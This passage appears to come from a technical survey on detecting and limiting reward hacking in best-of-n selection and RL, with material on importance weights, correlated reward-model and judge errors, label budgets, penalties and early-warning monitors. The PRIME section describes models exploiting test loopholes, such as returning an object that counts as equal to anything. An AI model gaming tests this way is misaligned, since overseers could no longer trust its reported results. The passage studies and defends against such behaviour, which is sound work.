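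The importance weights would also have shown this collapse, but only after training had changed the student, whereas the decile plot required no training. Truncated responses rose from 4.1 to 99.4 percent, which implies an ESS fraction of at most 0.04 relative to the untrained student.

Ten equal groups are too coarse for strong selection, however. Best-of-16 takes 81 percent of its outputs from the top tenth of the ranking, but best-of-256 takes half of its outputs from the top 0.3 percent. In the invented case where 1 percent of answers are trick answers that score highest, 90 percent of the top tenth are correct, compared with 70 percent of all answers, but best-of-256 is correct only 8 percent of the time.

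The groups should therefore contain equal shares of the *selected* outputs. For best-of-n with ten groups, the boundaries lie at ranks (k/10)^(1/n) for k from 1 to 9. This method needs many scored candidates but few labels. For example, the top 0.27 percent of candidates supplies half of the output of best-of-256. In a sample of 10,000, that is about 27 candidates, and labeling them would almost certainly reveal the trick answers.

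### Rescoring with another reward model

A second reward model can score far more outputs than people can read. Its scores for the samples with the largest weights will usually be lower than the first model's, even without exploitation, because selection favors outputs that the first model happened to overrate. If the true reward and both models' errors are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variances, the second score will be half the first on average. The warning sign is a second score that stops rising, or falls, as the first rises.

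A second reward model is more useful when its errors differ from the first model's. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. When the pretraining seeds differed, two models chose different winners among 16 candidates more than half of the time, and they scored each other's winners clearly lower than models with shared pretraining did. A second reward model built on the same base model is therefore a poor check on the first.

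All five models in a group preferred length and lists, despite their different pretraining. Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about ensembles, but they used labels from a gold reward model instead of human comparisons. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results. Averaging many reward models cancels their independent errors, but if the models share a bias, selection converges on what the biased average favors.

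More recent models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models, so using a different provider did not help much.

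If two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is also wrong in about 60 percent of the cases where the first is. The second judge therefore catches only about 40 percent of the first's errors, while an independent judge of equal accuracy would catch 92 percent.

A weaker judge can catch more errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open-weight ones, which were right about 66 percent of the time. Such a judge would catch about 55 percent of the frontier judge's errors but would also disagree with about a third of its correct decisions, so it is useful for choosing which outputs people should review, but not for overruling the frontier judge.

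Even a different kind of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built to make decisions, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no number of judges can rule out an error they all share. The proof treats each judge's score as true quality plus an error. Adding any quantity, such as a bonus for length, to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores and the disagreement between judges unchanged. The scores therefore cannot show whether length is part of quality or a mistake that all the judges make. Disagreement about the heaviest samples is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are good. Settling the question requires an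 outside measure of quality, such as human labels or an exact checker.

### What labels cost

The most direct check is to label outputs drawn in proportion to their weights and outputs drawn from the reference policy, and compare the averages. With n independent labels on each side and accuracy near a on both, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 30 labels on each side and accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so a difference must be at least about 26 points to reach two standard errors. The next table gives the number of labels at which a given difference equals two standard errors.

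| Difference | Accuracy | Labels on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 26 points | near 50% | 30 |
| 10 points | near 50% | 200 |
| 5 points | near 90% | about 290 |
| 1.5 points | near 90% | 3,200 |

In the invented case with trick answers, thirty labels on each side would easily reveal the damage done by best-of-256. But best-of-64 lowers accuracy from 70 to 53 percent, and with thirty labels on each side that 17-point loss is only about 1.4 standard errors. Smaller losses require far more labels. Schweisthal and colleagues measured a loss of 1.5 points for Qwen with the weak reward model. Even with 3,200 labels on each side, more than twice the number of questions in the GSM8K test set, a true loss of that size would reach two standard errors only about half of the time. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes roughly twice as many labels.

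Using the same prompts on both sides of the comparison can reduce the number of samples needed. If most prompts are so easy or so hard that both sampled answers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, only the few remaining prompts add much noise. For example, if the two answers differ in correctness on 5 percent of prompts, a 1.5-point loss equals two standard errors at about 890 prompts, with one answer per side for each prompt. If every prompt had the same 90 percent chance of a correct answer, the two answers would differ on 18 percent of prompts, and using the same prompts would save nothing.

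Votes from several language models are cheaper than human labels, but they are not independent. Hossain and colleagues estimated that ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 provide as much information as 3.5 independent ones. They also compared good and bad answers on test sets of 100 pairs, with ten votes per pair. For one type of question, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79 percent of the sets, compared with 52 percent for a test that counted each pair once. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. To check an alarm, that set should include some of the samples with the largest weights, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs may still misjudge those that selection favors.

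## Acting on a reading: limits on selection, true-reward estimates and other monitors

A low ESS fraction can help someone decide how much selection to allow until labels justify more, and how far to trust an estimate of true reward based on old labels. It can't prove that selection is exploiting the proxy.

### A limit on exposure

By the error bound, the mean error after selection is at most ε/√(ESS fraction), where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy. Someone who can tolerate a mean error of t should therefore keep

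$$\text{ESS fraction} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\right)^2$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05 and t is 0.2, the floor on the ESS fraction is 0.0625. Best-of-31 has an ESS fraction of 0.0635 and best-of-32 has 0.0615, so the largest allowed n is 31. With exponential weights and normally distributed scores, the same floor allows βσ up to about 1.66. In SMC, the weights must compare the final outputs with the reference policy, because each resampling step resets the usual ESS to its maximum.

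For best-of-n without ties, this is just a cap on n, set by a measured error and a stated tolerance. The cap limits how far the proxy can overstate quality, but it doesn't predict that quality will fall. With these numbers, if the mean proxy reward rises by more than t + ε = 0.25, the true reward must have risen too.

This limit is sensitive to errors in ε. If ε is actually 0.1 rather than 0.05, the floor should be 0.25, which permits only 7 candidates instead of 31. Using 31 would then risk a mean error of 0.40, twice the tolerance.

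A small set of labels can miss rare large errors and make ε look like zero, so an upper confidence limit is safer than the estimate. If m labels show no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of outputs with errors is about 3/m, so ε could be as high as √(3/m) when no error exceeds 1. For 100 labels that is 0.17, which allows only best-of-2 at the same tolerance. Justifying 31 candidates takes about 1,200 labels without an error.

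The bound can also be far too strict when answers are either right or wrong. If a proxy scores every answer in a group 0.8 and 80 percent of them are correct, each score is off by 0.2 or 0.8. The root-mean-square error is then 0.4, so the bound exceeds a tolerance of 0.2 at any level of selection, even though the average error is zero. Best-of-n without ties gives all outputs of the same rank the same weight, so one can average the errors at each within-prompt rank and compute ε from those averages. This needs more labels, particularly at the top ranks. It also needs a proxy on the same scale as the true reward, so a raw reward-model score must first be converted, for example into a predicted chance of being correct.

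A value of ε measured over many prompts limits only the average error over those prompts. If ε is 0.05 overall but a tenth of the prompts contain all the error, ε on those prompts is 0.16, and the mean error on them could be as high as 0.63 at n = 31.

### Penalizing concentration directly

Instead of a hard limit, the sampler can pay a price for concentration. Huang and colleagues do this in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims for the distribution that maximizes

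$$\text{mean proxy reward} \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,(C - 1)$$

C is the coverage coefficient, so C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy (many authors, including these, put the factor of one half into the definition). The penalty strength γ works in the opposite direction from the selection strength β, since a larger γ means weaker selection. The solution has the weights

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\gamma}\right)$$

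where r̂ is the proxy reward and λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. Outputs below the cutoff are never returned, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the proxy reward. With a KL penalty, it rises exponentially.

The algorithm draws a batch of outputs, finds the cutoff from their scores, and runs rejection sampling with the resulting weights. For example, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and a γ of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.65 and the weights are 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5.

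The invented case with trick answers shows the difference from a KL penalty. Let the 70 percent of correct answers score 0.8, the 29 percent of ordinary mistakes 0, and the 1 percent of trick answers 1. With unlimited samples, the two penalties give these results:

| γ | Correct answers, chi-squared penalty | ESS fraction, chi-squared penalty | Correct answers, KL penalty | ESS fraction, KL penalty |
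|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.6% | 0.71 | 95.6% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 0.69 | 90.4% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 94.6% | 0.64 | 56% | 0.051 |
| 0.02 | 88.7% | 0.42 | 0.3% | 0.010 |

A badly chosen γ does much less harm under the chi-squared penalty than under the KL penalty. But the same γ doesn't produce the same amount of selection under both. If we tune the KL penalty to reach the mean proxy reward that the chi-squared penalty reaches at γ = 0.1, it returns 95.1 percent correct answers, compared with 96.6 percent for the chi-squared penalty. Most of the chi-squared penalty's advantage in the table is therefore that it is less sensitive to the choice of γ. As γ approaches zero, both penalties end up returning only trick answers.

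With the straight-line weights and rewards between 0 and 1, no output can become more than 1 + 1/γ times as likely, so the ESS fraction can't fall below γ/(1 + γ). Setting γ to 1/15 guarantees the minimum of 0.0625 from the earlier example. Under a KL penalty, an output can become up to e^(1/γ) times as likely. At γ = 0.1 the two limits are 11 and about 22,000, so rejection sampling may need far more draws under the KL penalty.

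In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the amount of selection. Here γ sets the amount of selection, and the number of draws only has to be large enough. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed γ, true reward stays above a certain level however many draws the algorithm makes, though it can still fall with more draws if it starts out above that level. With γ near ε/√C*, the regret has the optimal order √C*·ε. To choose this γ, the user again needs to know ε, as well as how rarely the reference policy produces good answers.

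Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, using four reward models on three sets of tasks. It had a higher average than best-of-8,192 in eight of the twelve combinations, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest case was GSM8K with the weak OASST reward model, where the algorithm raised accuracy by 0.9 percent relative to the reference policy and best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6 percent. The comparison favors the new algorithm because they used the best γ for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n. They suspect that testing on tasks with right-or-wrong answers hides some of the algorithm's advantage, since best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal on such tasks.

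Yu and colleagues argue that such a penalty is too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike, whether or not the reward model misjudges them. This drawback comes from using only the weights.

### The training-time version and the KL penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, developed a similar penalty for reinforcement learning. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r under a base policy, which corresponds to the reference policy here. Reward hacking, in their definition, means that optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. They prove that

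$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(C-1)}\right]$$

where the σ's are standard deviations under the base policy. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the standardized proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − r². Unlike the exposure limit, this result doesn't need the two rewards to share a scale.

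Applying the result to best-of-n gives a simple test, if we use an output's rank as the proxy. The right-hand side is positive whenever

$$r^2 > 1 - \frac{3(2n-1)}{(n+1)^2}$$

Best-of-2 can't reduce true reward if rank and true reward are positively correlated. The same guarantee requires a correlation above 0.40 for best-of-4, 0.67 for best-of-8, 0.82 for best-of-16 and 0.95 for best-of-64. These thresholds are hard to reach for right-or-wrong answers. If 90 percent of reference answers are correct, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of only 0.52, which is enough for best-of-5 but not for any larger n.

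A KL penalty is weaker than a chi-squared penalty against rare outputs because it averages log w over the selected outputs, while the chi-squared penalty averages w itself. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 times its share of the new policy's outputs to the KL average, and 1,000 times that share to the chi-squared average. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting when developers train a model on a fixed set of preference data. They replace it by changing one line of direct preference optimization, a standard training method.

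The measured differences between the KL and chi-squared penalties are smaller than the theory might suggest. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. However, the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. The chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths, as in the invented case.

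In longer tasks, the choice of which distributions to compare mattered more than the choice between chi-squared and KL penalties. In one simulated task, the policy gave insulin to diabetes patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the base policy in every dose and still lead to very different blood sugar levels. Penalties on the doses alone gave true rewards (in thousands) of −74.8 with chi-squared and −73.4 with KL, both slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. Penalties that also covered the situations the policy reached gave −47.6 and −48.9. A monitor for an AI agent should therefore compute weights over whole episodes, even though their ESS fractions are much smaller and harder to estimate.

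### Estimating true reward from one label per prompt

Limits and penalties work with worst cases. To find out what selection actually does at each n, one needs labels, and Schweisthal and colleagues show how to get by with one per prompt. This suits a company that has logged one answer to each question along with the user's feedback. Their estimator also needs a pool of unlabeled answers to each prompt and a rough predictor of true reward, such as a curve that converts reward-model scores into chances of being correct. For m prompts, it is

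$$\hat V(n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[v_i(n) + w_i(n)\,\big(y_i - \hat\mu_i\big)\Big]$$

Here v_i(n) is the predicted true reward of the best-of-n winner on prompt i, averaged over all groups of n in the pool. The second term corrects the prediction. It subtracts the labeled answer's predicted reward μ̂_i from its label y_i and multiplies the difference by that answer's best-of-n weight.

Statisticians call such an estimator *doubly robust* because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. The ranks in the pool provide unbiased weights, so a bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. By contrast, 95 percent intervals based only on predictions never contained the true accuracy from n = 4 upward in any of the six combinations of language model and reward model.

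The correction can become noisy when a labeled answer has a large weight. Suppose the winner for a prompt has a predicted reward of 0.8, and the labeled answer has a predicted reward of 0.9 but is wrong. If the labeled answer's weight is 3, the prompt contributes 0.8 − 3 × 0.9 = −1.9 to the average. At n = 256, the top answer in a pool can have a weight of 256, which makes the correction about −230. Over 3,973 prompts, that one label lowers the estimated accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

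A low ESS is a reliable sign that the true reward is poorly known, whether that reward has risen or fallen. If the prediction errors have a typical size s and are unrelated to the weights, the standard error of the estimate is about s/√ESS, where ESS is computed over the labeled answers. With s = 0.4 and the ESS of about 25 that Schweisthal and colleagues report at n = 256, the standard error is 8 points. That implies a 95 percent interval about 31 points wide, and the reported widths range from 13 to 36 points.

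Even these intervals are too narrow. At n = 256, they contained the true accuracy in only 75 to 90 percent of the repetitions, instead of 95. This is probably because the sample often misses the few labels with huge weights, which makes the estimated error too small as well. Reweighting the labels without a predictor gave intervals that had 92 to 95 percent coverage but were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

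The formula for the standard error also gives, in advance, the largest n that a set of labels can support. A standard error of 2 points with s = 0.4 requires an ESS of 400. With 3,973 labels, the ESS fraction must then be at least 0.10, so n can be at most 19. At n = 256, the same precision would take about 51,000 logged labels. If new labels can still be collected, running best-of-256 and labeling the answers it returns would take only about 400.

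### Choosing n without doing harm

Choosing the n with the highest estimated true reward is risky because the highest of several noisy estimates is often highest by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, Safe Improvement. For each n, it computes a lower confidence limit on the improvement over a single draw, and it lowers these limits to account for the number of comparisons. It then chooses the n with the highest limit, or keeps n = 1 if no limit is above zero. With enough data, the chance of choosing an n that is worse than a single draw is at most 5 percent.

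Each rule was tested 100 times per combination, each time with a different random set of labeled answers. The harm rate is the share of repetitions in which the chosen n had lower test accuracy than a single draw. For Qwen with OASST, where every tested n above 1 did harm, Safe Improvement reduced the harm rate from 73 to 14 percent and the average loss from 0.82 to 0.19 points. For Llama with OASST, the harm rate fell from 53 to 12 percent.

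These rates are still above 5 percent, which fits the poor coverage at large n. Allowing n = 512 as well, where the ESS is only about 10, raised them to 33 percent for Qwen and 24 percent for Llama. So the ESS should limit the range of n before the selection rule is applied. With reweighting alone, the cautious rule did harm in at most 1 percent of repetitions, because its wide intervals rarely support any change.

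Caution reduces the gain when the reward model is good. For Llama with the Skywork reward model, always using 256 candidates gained 15.9 points, while Safe Improvement gained 14.1 with the doubly robust estimator and only 8.9 with simple reweighting. A good predictor of true reward is therefore useful, even though the estimate is unbiased without one.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, uses far more labels. It needs a calibration set in which every output has both a proxy reward and a true reward. It replaces the proxy rewards with ranks and then solves for the setting at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero. For best-of-n, the equation is

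$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

where r(u) is the average true reward at rank u. The method can also tune the strength of soft best-of-n, and a variant that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution.

Khalaf and colleagues regard calibration as a one-time step, for which a stronger reward model or a language model judge could provide the scores. Their test data contain about 10 million gold scores. Collecting that many human labels would be infeasible, but collecting 3,973 is feasible. HedgeTune also gives no confidence limits.

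The method assumes that the curve has at most one turning point, but the earlier counterexample has two, a peak and a low point. The slope is zero at both, so a root-finder that starts in the wrong place can return the worst setting. Someone who has all the labels can easily avoid this by computing the expected true reward at every n and looking at the whole curve.

### Other early signals

*Ensemble disagreement* is the spread of several reward models' scores for the same output. It depends on the outputs themselves, so it can differ between two reward models at the same n, unlike the ESS fraction of best-of-n. Coste and colleagues tested it as a correction to the score, so their results give no lead time for an alarm. Ensemble disagreement also misses errors that all the models share.

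Two studies from 2026 did measure lead time, both in reinforcement learning on programming problems. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on incomplete tests with three known loopholes, one of which was to return an object that counts as equal to anything. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that pass the incomplete tests but fail the complete ones, and asked it whether each program solves the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which two other language models rated all three answers highly.

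On average over the training runs, the score passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before exploits reached a lasting 25 percent of the model's own programs at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so this lead needs confirmation on new runs, although the score also passed nearby thresholds before exploits reached that level.

The better evidence for the PRIME score compares training checkpoints that looked equally harmless, with exploits in less than 5 percent of programs. Twenty steps later, the exploit rate was 37 percent for checkpoints with a high score and 5 percent for those with a low score. An ESS alarm would have to pass the same kind of test, by predicting future harm among runs that currently behave the same.

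A high PRIME score doesn't mean that exploitation is under way. When the researchers switched a model to the complete tests, exploits fell from 40 to 3 percent of its programs, while the score stayed near 0.73. The score was still informative, because exploits returned to 25 percent within 22 steps after the researchers restored the incomplete tests, compared with 164 steps in the original training.

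In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run starts, the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs will be exploits. For each training prompt, their simulator stores the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and any other result. It then repeatedly samples results and updates these probabilities using rules fitted to earlier runs.

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs with 33 different training setups, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted eight unseen setups for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median step was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation with the actual order of the setups was 0.85. Five real runs of the same setup predicted further runs less accurately, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of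 0.67, because the timing varies so much from run to run. The share of exploits before training also predicted the timing poorly. The researchers then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, exploits became dominant 97 percent later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones.

| Signal | What it observes | What it predicts | How researchers tested it |
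|---|---|---|---|
| ESS fraction | Importance weights | The largest possible mean error, if ε is known | Mostly through accuracy at known n; a correlation with success in SMC |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models' scores for one output | Which scores are unreliable | As a correction to the score, up to 12,500 candidates |
| PRIME score | A model's answers about programs with known exploits | The exploit rate up to 60 steps later | Training on programming problems with three loopholes |
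| SimHack | Results of earlier training runs | The step at which half of the outputs are exploits | Eight unseen training setups, ten runs each |

Early warning is better supported for PRIME and SimHack than for the ESS fraction, but both methods require much more knowledge. PRIME needs examples of the exploits, and SimHack needs a detector for them as well as reference runs in the same environment. Neither applies directly to best-of-n. The model doesn't change as n grows, so its PRIME score doesn't change either. A simulator is unnecessary because one labeled pool gives the true-reward curve for every n up to the pool size.

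### A short procedure

For someone about to increase n, or the selection strength in another method, the steps are as follows.

1. *Baseline.* Calculate the ESS fraction that the settings alone would produce and compare it with the logged value for each prompt. In best-of-n without ties the two agree apart from sampling error, so go straight to the limit.
2. *Limit.* Estimate ε from labeled reference outputs, take its upper confidence limit, choose a tolerance t, and keep the ESS fraction above (ε/t)². Until there are enough labels for a useful estimate of ε, stay at a small n.
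3. *Labels.* Work out the ESS of the labeled answers at each n, and drop every n for which s/√ESS is larger than the differences that matter. Estimate true reward at the remaining values with the doubly robust estimator. For a larger n, label some of the outputs that it actually selects.
4. *Checks.* Read the outputs with the largest weights next to ordinary ones, and rescore them with a reward model that makes different errors. Do this at regular intervals, even if ESS is high, because common exploits barely change it.
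5. *Decision.* Choose the n with the highest lower confidence limit on improvement, and return to a single draw if none is above zero. Labels that show a clear improvement justify going past the limit in step 2, which only covers the worst case. If the labels show a loss, reduce n or repair the reward model. If they can't settle the matter, keep the current n and collect more of them.

A new language model, reward model or mix of prompts changes ε and the true-reward curve, so all five steps need repeating.
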